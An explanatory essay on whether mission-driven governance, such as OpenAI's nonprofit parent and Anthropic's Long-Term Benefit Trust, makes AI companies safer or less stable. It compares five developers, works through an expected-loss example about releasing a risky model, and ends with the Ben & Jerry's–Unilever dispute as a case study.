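# Whether mission-driven governance makes AI companies safer or less stable

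## What is mission-driven governance, and which AI companies have it?

Mission-driven governance means company rules that allow or require the people in charge to put a stated public purpose above profit. Two leading AI developers have such rules. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, answers to a nonprofit foundation whose purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company the power to elect most of its board. Both companies have taken money from investors who expect a return, and Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026.

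The combination is rare. Many companies profess a social purpose, and some charities own businesses. But in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) could find only one other company, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that took investors' money and let people the investors had not chosen overrule them for a mission sharply at odds with their interests.

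### How control of a company normally works

Shareholders control an ordinary company by electing its board of directors, usually with one vote per share. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. Shareholders who dislike the results can elect other directors, go to court, or sell their shares.

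In the United States these duties lean towards shareholders' returns. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes a norm of maximising shareholders' wealth, which is strongest in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate. The norm favours profit when profit conflicts with safety, but judges do not police it closely. Under the "business judgment rule", they defer to decisions that directors make honestly and with adequate information. A cautious board can therefore delay a risky product and defend the delay as good for the business in the long run.

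Directors of a for-profit company have much less legal freedom to pursue a mission if they openly put it ahead of shareholders' interests. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that the directors of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had adopted to preserve the company's culture. *AI Governance*, an essay from the investment firm Variant, interprets the ruling to mean that directors of a for-profit company cannot protect a "culture" at shareholders' expense.

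Technology founders often limit other shareholders' control by keeping shares with extra votes. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now owns his AI company xAI, planned to give insiders ten votes a share and the public one, according to CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*. A founder with such shares may be as hard to remove as any trustee. But he is still an owner, usually with a fortune tied to the share price, and his extra votes don't oblige him to put a public purpose first.

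### Nonprofit parents, benefit corporations and purpose trusts

A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute its surplus, and its directors typically choose their own successors. It also cannot raise money by selling shares, a severe handicap in a field that needs as much capital as AI does. The usual solution is to place a for-profit company underneath the nonprofit. Investors buy stakes in the for-profit, while the nonprofit's board keeps the power to decide who runs it.

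OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In 2019 it moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Fried and Reiter quote the warning to investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

Fried and Reiter argue that severe conflict between mission and profit arises only when a company has both investors and a mission that may require it to turn away profitable work. A nonprofit parent alone does not create that conflict. A charitable trust appoints every director of The Hershey Company, the chocolate maker, but the trustees have a duty to keep cash flowing to a school, so they want much the same thing as the other shareholders. The foundation that controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk also depends on the company's profits to fund its grants. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has a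 nonprofit parent but no outside investors.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware's statute assigns no weights to these, so, as Fried and Reiter point out, a board could count profit as a third of the total, or as a fifth. The directors satisfy their duties if they were informed, had no personal interest in the outcome, and made a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved.

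PBC status allows a board to choose safety over profit, an option the Craigslist directors lacked when they tried to protect their company's culture. But it does not give the board a reason to do so. Unless another rule prevents it, shareholders still elect a PBC's directors and can replace those who sacrifice too much profit. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a company can use the public benefit as a pretext while pursuing profit. Variant adds that Delaware checks only whether the board considered the public benefit, not whether the board weighed it correctly.

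Benefit corporation status can also be temporary. xAI incorporated in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the form, a month later. Its new charter promised "a material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 xAI gave up the status by amending its charter again, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices. The change attracted so little notice that xAI still described itself as a benefit corporation in its lawsuit against OpenAI as late as May 2025. No outside body with a duty to the mission blocked the amendment.

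In a purpose trust, trustees hold property that they must manage for a stated aim, rather than for a person or group of people as in most trusts. If a company issues such a trust a special share with the right to elect directors, the trustees take over part of the shareholders' role without sharing in the profits.

Anthropic combines this device with PBC status, which permits its board to weigh safety against profit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, and sitting trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. The trust's single share elects four of the board's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trustees do not run the company. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves and can only elect directors willing to do it, according to NDTV Profit's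 *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

### Guardians and their insulation

A guardian is a director or trustee who was not chosen by investors and can override them for the sake of the mission. The OpenAI Foundation's directors are guardians, and so are Anthropic's trustees, who act through the directors they elect.

Guardians are fully insulated if investors cannot remove them, and partly insulated if investors can do so only under strict conditions. Partial insulation typically involves what Fried and Reiter call a kill switch, a rule that lets a supermajority of stockholders end the guardians' powers. Anthropic has one, which it calls a failsafe, so Fried and Reiter class its guardians as partly insulated. They class OpenAI's guardians as fully insulated.

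The label "mission-driven governance" fits Anthropic less neatly now that its shares trade publicly, since its seven co-founders hold a bare majority of the general shareholder vote. The commentator thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (an S-1 is the document a company files before it sells shares to the public) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, insiders are best placed to override it, and people who bought shares on the exchange have little say.

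Fried and Reiter find three beliefs behind a decision to appoint guardians. The first is that a company should serve society at large, not only its shareholders, employees and suppliers. The second is that directors appointed by investors cannot be trusted to do this, since they owe their seats to investors and their pay often rises with the share price. The third is that guardians can represent society in the investors' place.

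A person can accept the first two beliefs and reject the last, which is the one Fried and Reiter criticise most strongly. In law, an agent acts for a principal, who can give instructions and end the relationship. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals" because society did not select them and cannot recall them. Someone who distrusts directors chosen by investors might therefore prefer regulation, or board seats filled by the government or by AI safety organisations, both of which McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss.

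The beliefs also describe some companies better than others. Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic chose their guardians, while OpenAI inherited its own from its start as a nonprofit. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI tried to free its business from the nonprofit's control, but it dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

### Five AI developers compared

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no guardians, though DeepMind's founders tried to change that. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had negotiated for years for more autonomy and had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure like those nonprofits use, arguing that a single corporation should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks that year. DeepMind's leaders were asking Google to give up control it already had, whereas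 Ben & Jerry's secured its independent board as part of its sale to Unilever in 2000, when Unilever still needed its agreement.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes, yet most of the company's directors are independent (Dastin, Kerber and Wang 2026, *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain Board Control*). Stock exchanges use "independent" to mean independent of the company and its management. Shareholders still elect these directors, so Meta's directors owe their seats chiefly to Zuckerberg.

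xAI has been part of SpaceX since a merger in February 2026, which BetaNews' *SpaceX Merges With xAI in Historic $1.25 Trillion Deal* (2026) describes. SpaceX listed its shares in June. Musk holds 84% of its votes, according to Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap*, and a merger with his carmaker Tesla, under negotiation in late November, might reduce that to about 74%.

The entries below are current as of November 2026, except OpenAI's, which date from May. In November, OpenAI had not yet listed its shares and was reportedly considering a 2027 listing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic's entry relies on KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* for the founders' role in electing the remaining directors.

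| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board | Who can put safety above profit | Who can remove those people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation | The company's directors, who must consider only the mission on safety and security; the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can block company actions | The Foundation can remove company directors. Two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes can remove up to a third of them in a year, but the Foundation picks the replacements. Foundation directors choose their own successors | Fried and Reiter |
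| Anthropic | PBC with a purpose trust | The trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' votes dominate the election of the rest | The directors, when they balance profit against the mission; the trustees, through their choice of directors | The trust can remove the directors it elects. Trustees choose their successors; founders and employees together can overrule the trust | The Tech Portal; KSL; thezvi |
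| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a for-profit Texas corporation | Shareholders, with Musk holding 84% of votes | Musk and the board, within ordinary directors' discretion | In practice, Musk | Parekh; SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, a for-profit company under Alphabet | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom the founders hold ten-vote shares | Google's managers and Alphabet's board, within ordinary directors' discretion | Alphabet's board and shareholders | Future of Life Institute for the legal form |
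| Meta | For-profit company | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding a majority of votes | Zuckerberg and the board, within ordinary directors' discretion | In practice, Zuckerberg | Dastin and colleagues |

The companies in the last three rows can still be careful. Musk or Zuckerberg could hold back a dangerous model, and few shareholders could stop them. But these companies have no one with both the duty to insist on caution and the power to do so when the controlling owner disagrees.

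### Too little or too much

The standard criticism of guardians is that they can do too little to prevent drift, in which a company's mission gradually gives way to commercial pressure. An AI company repeatedly needs new capital, and investors can attach terms to it. The company also relies on larger technology firms as partners, on founders it can hardly replace, and on employees who are paid partly in shares. Under these pressures, guardians can keep all their formal powers but seldom use them.

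Fried and Reiter accept that danger but also warn of the opposite one, that guardians will do too much. Investors cannot dismiss guardians, and no pay scheme can reward them for serving a goal as open-ended as the good of humanity, so there is little to correct a guardian who is mistaken. Such guardians may harm investors and set back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call double trouble. At Ben & Jerry's, for example, the independent directors tried to end sales of the ice cream in Israel, and the dispute ended with the Israeli licensee holding a permanent right to sell it there.

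Both criticisms draw on OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The directors took him back within days under pressure from Microsoft and nearly all the staff. The Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey *Artificial Intelligence* treats his return as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. Fried and Reiter treat the dismissal as an overreach that nearly wiped out the investors and may have left the company less safe. The remedies also conflict, because preventing drift requires giving guardians more protection from investors, while preventing double trouble requires giving investors a way to remove them. Anthropic's kill switch serves the latter purpose, but Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

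## Why might AI risk justify a board that investors cannot remove?

Supporters of a board that investors cannot remove think AI developers could do more damage than they could pay for, and that governments may not act in time to prevent it. They think this makes AI developers different from chemical companies and banks, which can also ruin people who own no part of them but whose shareholders still choose their boards. They add that a company's promise to hold back is worth little if the people who would profit from breaking it can replace the board.

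### The public has no contract with the company

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company created its trust, starting from the idea of externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly, so they can bargain over terms or walk away. The general public has no contract with the company and cannot charge it for the risks it creates. Anthropic believes AI may produce externalities on an unprecedented scale, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity itself, along with enormous benefits to health and safety. But only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, so the larger the effects on outsiders, the less Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to serve them.

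The prospectus for Anthropic's listing has a similar imbalance. It spends 69,800 words on risks to investors and says little about risks to everyone else, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), which calls for a second kind of prospectus to fill the gap. The document does acknowledge that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" (*Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, Los Angeles Times, 2026) and that Anthropic's efforts to reduce those risks may fail. Investors who find this alarming can decline to buy the shares, but people who never considered buying them face the same risks without having that choice.

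### Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth

Courts can make a company pay damages for some of the harm it causes outsiders. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that advocacy groups have already sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. But shareholders have limited liability. If a company owes more than it owns, its shares become worthless and some victims go unpaid, because they have no claim on the shareholders' other property.

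A hypothetical company worth $1tn is deciding whether to release a new model. The release would earn $20bn but has a 1% chance of doing $10tn of harm. If that harm occurred, damages would destroy the company, so shareholders would bear $1tn of the harm and everyone else would bear $9tn.

| | Gain from the release | Loss if the harm occurs | Expected loss, at a 1% chance | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
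| Shareholders | $20bn | $1tn | $10bn | Gain of $10bn |
| Everyone else | None | $9tn | $90bn | Loss of $90bn |
| Society as a whole | $20bn | $10tn | $100bn | Loss of $80bn |

Shareholders who care only about money should want the release, even though it would lose society $80bn on average. They gain on average if the chance of disaster is below 2%, but society gains only if it is below 0.2%. If the possible harm were $100tn, society's threshold would fall to 0.02%, while the shareholders' would stay at 2% because they could still lose only $1tn.

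The company's value in the example is realistic, because The Tech Portal valued Anthropic's outstanding shares at about $1.1tn at the offer price. The probability and size of the harm are invented, and nobody knows the figures for any real model. The example also assumes that customers pay the full value of what they get. If the model were worth over $80bn more to them than they paid, society would gain from the release too, and a cautious board would do harm by blocking it.

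The conflict disappears if the possible harm is smaller than the company's value and courts make the company pay for all of it, because shareholders then bear the whole loss and have good reason to avoid it. This fits the limited role of Anthropic's trust. Anthropic does not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday decisions, where it thinks safety and commercial success usually support each other. It justifies the trust by "the potential for extreme events", and gives the example of making sure managers test a model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

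This does not mean that the law forces directors to approve the release. Weiss argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that fear of shareholder lawsuits is largely overstated. But shareholders who expect to gain $10bn can elect less cautious directors. A trustee without shares gains nothing from the $20bn and has the same stake in avoiding disaster as any other member of the public.

There is some evidence that companies take fewer risks when shareholders cannot remove those in charge. McDonnell and Rozenshtein summarise research on companies owned by foundations, which are common in Denmark. These companies generally perform about as well financially as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk. There is less research on their social effects, but it is also fairly favourable. However, a foundation that lives on its company's profits, as Novo Nordisk's does, has a financial reason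 to protect the business, so its caution is weak evidence of whether guardians would turn down $20bn to protect people outside the company.

### Regulators know less than the company and act later

Governments usually regulate externalities such as pollution. McDonnell and Rozenshtein give several reasons why this may work badly for AI. Regulators nearly always know less than the companies they oversee, and the gap may be wider in AI because the field changes so quickly. Companies can also move their research abroad. Governments that want AI for military purposes may be reluctant to restrain it, and could become its most dangerous users. Even Fried and Reiter, who are critical of guardians, accept that governments have limited ability to regulate AI and that guardians inside the companies could therefore benefit society.

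Before the public sees a new model, managers also have to choose between releasing it sooner and testing it for longer. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told Time that a company gains a clear commercial advantage from having the best model on the market for longer. But its safety researchers can be more confident in a model if they have more time to test it after training. The time pressure may grow as AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic's prospectus warns that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A regulator that has to gather evidence and write rules would have even less time.

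Guardians can act earlier if they have the right information. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) describe the powers they helped draft as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The company must give trustees advance notice of certain major actions, and trustees can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

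Directors who have access to information may still not understand it, though. Weiss distinguishes between directors who neglect safety because they have other priorities and directors who honestly fail to recognise a danger. Removing investors' influence helps with conflicting priorities but not with poor judgment, and it may make judgment worse because outside guardians tend to know less about the technology than the founders do.

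### Those who profit from breaking a promise must not be able to cancel it

Suppose the company in the example had promised years earlier never to release a model with a 1% chance of catastrophe. The promise cost nothing to make, but once the model exists, keeping it costs shareholders an expected $10bn. If shareholders control the board, they can elect directors who will abandon the promise. Employees, customers and governments can foresee this, so they have little reason to rely on it.

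On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. He added that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150bn at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). On the example's figures, the owners of a 10% stake would expect to gain $1bn from the dangerous release. Amodei may be sincere, but outsiders cannot check, and he will not run the company forever. Guardians with no shares are meant to hold the company to that promise either way.

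PBC status is too weak for this purpose because it permits caution without requiring it. Israel told Time that he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that neglected the mission. Anthropic cites this lack of accountability to the public as a reason for adding the trust.

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles, in 2018. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote most of it, according to Time. It contains an especially demanding promise. Because OpenAI worried that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence could become a race that leaves no time for safety precautions, it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to succeeding first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In the Charter, OpenAI also says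 that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders.

Investors would have a strong reason to cancel that promise, since it requires the company to stop competing just when the payoff is closest. OpenAI's newer principles, set out in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), repeat the mission but include neither the promise to stop competing nor the duty to humanity. They say only that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026) notes that artificial general intelligence, the focus of the 2018 text, is now just one part of the company's plans.

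The people in charge of a company can abandon a published principle whenever they want, so supporters of insulating the board from investors rely on control of the company instead. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's attempt to remove its business from nonprofit control, describes that control as a way to use market forces without letting them overwhelm the charitable purpose.

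The same permanence makes mistakes hard to correct. Anthropic calls its trust an experiment and says such designs are rarely right the first time. It therefore added the failsafe and made the required supermajority grow as the trust gained power. Morley and colleagues explain that the need for commitment increases as the technology becomes more powerful.

The easier the supermajority is to assemble, the weaker this kind of commitment is. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, complained that Anthropic had neither published the details nor shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter noted that the full terms were still not public. Even a strong commitment does little to reassure outsiders if they cannot read its terms.

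### Objection: diversified shareholders would suffer too

The worked example assumes that shareholders own only the AI company. Many investors hold shares in hundreds of companies, and a catastrophe would damage most of those companies. Suppose a fund owns the same proportion of every company, including the AI developer. If more than $1tn of the $9tn of harm to outsiders fell on the other companies, a 1% chance of that harm would outweigh the $10bn expected gain from the release, and the fund would want the developer to hold back. This is a serious objection to the example, because one-ninth of the outside harm is not a high threshold.

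Such investors, including index funds and American retirement plans, are likely to buy Anthropic's shares over time, according to *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026). But the founders can still outvote them, and nearly $150bn of the founders' wealth depends on this one company.

Some of Anthropic's other large investors also have reasons to want AI to grow quickly. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, TSMC and other chip and cloud companies bought $26bn of shares in a private sale alongside the listing, according to the Korea Times. AI developers are important customers for these companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that strategic business partners hold most of a class of non-voting shares, which limits their formal power. But Weiss points out that anyone who controls the money or computing power a developer needs can influence it without voting.

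A diversified fund also counts only losses that reduce the value of its investments. It has no financial reason to count deaths that leave share prices unchanged, or harm to people who own no shares. It might help guardians, but it would not protect everyone they are supposed to protect.

### Objection: protecting the public is the government's job

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were two of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Time reports that they later argued that self-regulation will be unenforceable without outside oversight, especially when the potential profits are immense, and that "Governments must play an active role". Altman also writes that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes, and not only from AI developers. An elected government can claim to represent the public in a way that trustees who choose their own successors cannot.

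The usual reply is that regulation can work together with guardians whom investors cannot remove. A government can set minimum standards, and guardians can deal with dangers that the rules did not foresee or that appear while legislators are still debating. This is a sound argument for adding guardians to regulation, but a poor one for replacing regulation with them.

Guardians could even delay regulation. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that the greatest risk of such structures may be that they lull regulators into a false sense of security. The risk is greater if the guardians are weak, because a government might then hold off on regulating while relying on a safeguard that does not work. Safety laws and outside audits would make that mistake less likely. Regulation can also restrain every developer in a country at once, which no company's guardians can do.

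### Objection: rivals will take up what one company gives up

Fried and Reiter doubt that guardians at one or two companies would do society much good. They argue that unless guardians become common across the industry, "unguarded" companies will rush to seize the profitable opportunities that "guarded" ones give up for their mission. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that for-profit rivals may find it easier to attract capital and talented engineers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own approach might not fully reduce, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

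How much this weakens the case depends on what the rival would have done otherwise. Suppose the company in the example holds back, and a rival responds by releasing an equally dangerous model that it would not otherwise have released. The chance of disaster is still 1%, and the rival collects the $20bn. If the rival is careless and its model has a 3% chance of causing the same harm, society's expected loss rises from $80bn to $280bn, so the guardians' restraint has made things worse. But if the rival was going to release its own 1% model anyway, the two releases together would have carried nearly a 2% chance of disaster, so holding one back cuts the danger roughly in half.

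Restraint can also give developers more time to reduce the risk. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability "could greatly reduce the risk" of disaster. Moran reports that he assumed developers would spend the time on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. A company that pauses alone delays those capabilities only until its rivals catch up, and not at all if it is already behind. Anthropic seems to accept this. Its prospectus, as thezvi reads it, says that the company will not slow frontier AI development alone and that, beyond letting outside evaluators work inside the company, it wants the whole industry to act together.

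Supporters of insulation reply that a leading company can do more than withhold products. It can set norms, share its safety methods and tell governments what the newest models can do. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be safer. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* expresses the company's hope that its rules for testing and safeguarding models will inspire policymakers and other developers. OpenAI's Charter commits it to spreading safety research across the field. Fried and Reiter's objection that a rival can cancel a company's restraint by picking up an abandoned product applies only partly to this kind of influence, because a rival that copies a safety method spreads its benefit.

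However, a company has to stay near the front of AI development to have influence. OpenAI says in its Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough, and Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders hold a similar view. To keep up, the company has to keep releasing competitive models, which puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. Guardians who accept this reasoning could approve almost any release as necessary for influence, and so let the company drift from its mission while believing they are serving it.

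A company can also publish safety research or brief a government without guardians. Guardians make a difference only if they keep the company doing these things when the cost is high, or if they refuse the rare release that is too dangerous. In the worked example, the release would be justified only if the influence gained from it were worth more than $80bn to society, and the guardians would have no reliable way to tell whether it was.

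## Why might guardians who answer to nobody destabilise a company?

Guardians sometimes have to decide whether to give up profit for a benefit they cannot measure, and they will make some of these decisions badly. In an ordinary company, shareholders can replace directors whose mistakes cost them money. Fried and Reiter ask what happens when nobody can replace the guardians.

Ordinary directors pay attention to shareholders because shareholders can remove them. Nobody can remove fully insulated guardians, including the public they act for, and their mission is too open-ended for a company to tie their pay to it. A trustee without shares, who gained nothing from the dangerous release in the earlier example, would also lose nothing after destroying $20bn by mistake.

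Guardians have so little to gain from a fight that they may give in to commercial pressure and let the company drift from its mission. But if they resist, nobody can stop them when they misread the mission or overestimate their own power. They may also pursue a private cause in the mission's name. Fried and Reiter point out that people's motives are often hidden, sometimes even from themselves, so outsiders may not be able to tell a sincere guardian from a self-serving one. And since guardians choose their own successors, the guardians twenty years later may have priorities that nobody imagined at the start.

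Harm to investors does not prove that guardians have failed, because a company appoints them so that they can sacrifice profit for the mission. Their success also depends on what happened to the mission.

| | Mission advanced | Mission not advanced |
|---|---|---|
| **Investors not harmed** | Everyone gains, though the company might have done the same without guardians | Unclear: the guardians may have been too timid, or nothing may have needed their intervention |
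| **Investors harmed** | The design worked as intended: investors paid for a public benefit | The design failed: investors paid and the public got nothing. If the mission also went backwards, this is double trouble |

Double trouble is the one outcome that neither investors nor guardians could have wanted. Fried and Reiter judge the mission as the guardians understood it, so a critic who dislikes the guardians' aims must still show that the guardians set back those aims before calling the arrangement a failure. Fried and Reiter believe this happened at Ben & Jerry's, and again when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023.

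### The 2000 agreement with Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They kept control after the company first sold shares to the public in 1984, because their shares carried extra votes. The company paid livable wages, supported sustainable farming and opposed a growth hormone used on dairy cows. Cohen and Greenfield were also its largest shareholders, so when they gave up profit for a cause, they bore part of the cost.

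By 1999 Ben & Jerry's shares had lost nearly half their peak value. Unilever, a consumer-goods conglomerate, bought the company the next year for $326m, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. To secure the deal, Unilever accepted a board of eleven on which it filled only two seats, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine seats went to independent directors, the first of whom had sat on the old board. After that, a majority of the nine chose new independent directors and could remove existing ones, but Unilever could not remove them even though it owned the whole company.

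However, Unilever appointed the chief executive, who managed the staff and had primary responsibility for finances and operations. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the "essential integrity" of the brand, and it directed the company's charitable giving. It could also stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that most board members reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity.

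The governing documents listed eleven social priorities, which Fried and Reiter summarise as sustainability, support for nonprofits and cooperatives, philanthropy, and opposition to the growth hormone and to genetically modified ingredients. The mission could evolve only in ways consistent with the company's "historical social mission", which its articles described as progressive but nonpartisan.

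These terms left room for conflict. A foreign licence, for example, is a commercial contract, which falls under operations, but it also uses the trademark, so the board could block it.

### Two decades without open conflict

For about twenty years the two sides settled their differences in private. The company released flavours supporting progressive causes, including one for Barack Obama's presidency in 2009 and another for action on climate change in 2015.

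The board also tried to influence operations. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors later said in a court filing that the closure would have devastated the local economy, and that Unilever dropped the plan after they objected. If their account is right, the guardians protected a community from a decision the owner would otherwise have made, as the arrangement's designers intended.

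Relations were often tense, and the independent directors sometimes considered suing Unilever for breach of the agreement. But these disputes did not become a public fight, and Fried and Reiter accept that the arrangement worked well enough during this period.

### The Israeli licence

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s. His sales area included land that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders, such as the Jewish Quarter of Jerusalem's Old City. Around 2014, activists began pressing the board to stop sales in these territories. Anuradha Mittal, who became the board's chair in 2018, increasingly focused on the issue.

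In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. That October the company amended Zinger's licence to cover only "the State of Israel", but he kept selling in the territories. Fried and Reiter think he had little choice, because Israeli law forbids a company that sells in Israel to refuse sales in the territories. If they are right, the board could end sales in the territories only by ending them in Israel too.

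On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The company said that selling in the territories was inconsistent with its values. The announcement also included a promise to "stay in Israel through a different arrangement", which the chief executive had inserted against the board's wishes. The board told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position, and accused Unilever and the chief executive of violating the acquisition agreement. Unilever replied that it remained fully committed to Israel.

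### The backlash and the 2022 deal

Politicians from both American parties criticised the decision. More than 30 states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone held $111m of Unilever's shares. Zinger sued both companies, Israeli customers brought two class actions, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. Some of Unilever's shareholders sued too, claiming that it had misled them about the risks, but a court dismissed their case.

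Unilever's share price fell by as much as 6% in July 2021, cutting its market value by almost $10bn. In early 2022 Terry Smith, a British fund manager, criticised the company's "ludicrous" obsession with social issues at the expense of performance. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund had been buying Unilever shares, advised its chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and in September Jope announced that he would retire.

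By then Unilever had already reversed the directors' decision. In June 2022 it settled with Zinger by transferring to him everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories, including the rights to the brand's Hebrew name and logo but not the English trademarks. His licence had only six months left, but as an owner he could sell for as long as he liked, without the consent from Ben & Jerry's that a renewal would have required. This is why Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

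The directors sued in July, arguing that the transfer breached the agreement and would take away their control of the brand. In the settlement that December, Unilever promised to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective. The two sides later set the amount at $2m a year for at least ten years. Unilever also agreed to pay $5m in two instalments to human rights and humanitarian organisations that Mittal would select, provided Unilever did not reasonably object.

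Fried and Reiter count these payments among the costs guardians imposed on investors. But at least $20m for Palestinian farmers would also help the cause the directors cared about. Although the directors failed to stop the sales, they might still have served their wider purpose if Unilever had paid in full, which they say it did not.

### The spin-off and the fight over the board

The settlement soon broke down. Unilever rejected the first two organisations that Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator ruled that its refusal was reasonable. She proposed two more, and Unilever refused again. In November 2024 the directors sued again. They accused Unilever of failing to make the payments, blocking four attempts to speak about Israel on social media, and threatening to dismantle the board and sue its members. Unilever denied the claims. In June 2025 it cut off funding to the Ben & Jerry's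 Foundation, which had been receiving about $5m a year from the company, saying the trustees had resisted an audit.

In December 2025 Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice-cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company. It had described the plan as an attempt to win back shareholders' confidence. Fried and Reiter suspect that it also wanted to get away from the independent directors. Unilever kept 19.9% of Magnum, however, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

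Magnum quickly imposed a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which Unilever had not done in 25 years, and applied it retroactively, disqualifying Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had left and the two who remained had links to the parent company or to Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026). Magnum maintains that the directors had become ineligible to serve and that it acted within its rights. The former directors call the move corporate overreach.

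On 21 August 2026, a federal judge in New York dismissed seven of the ten claims in the Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Magnum and Unilever, along with part of an eighth. The two claims that survived in full concern missed payments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) reports that one reason for the dismissals was that neither the independent directors nor the foundation had the right to sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf. A dispute over the governance of the board is still before the court.

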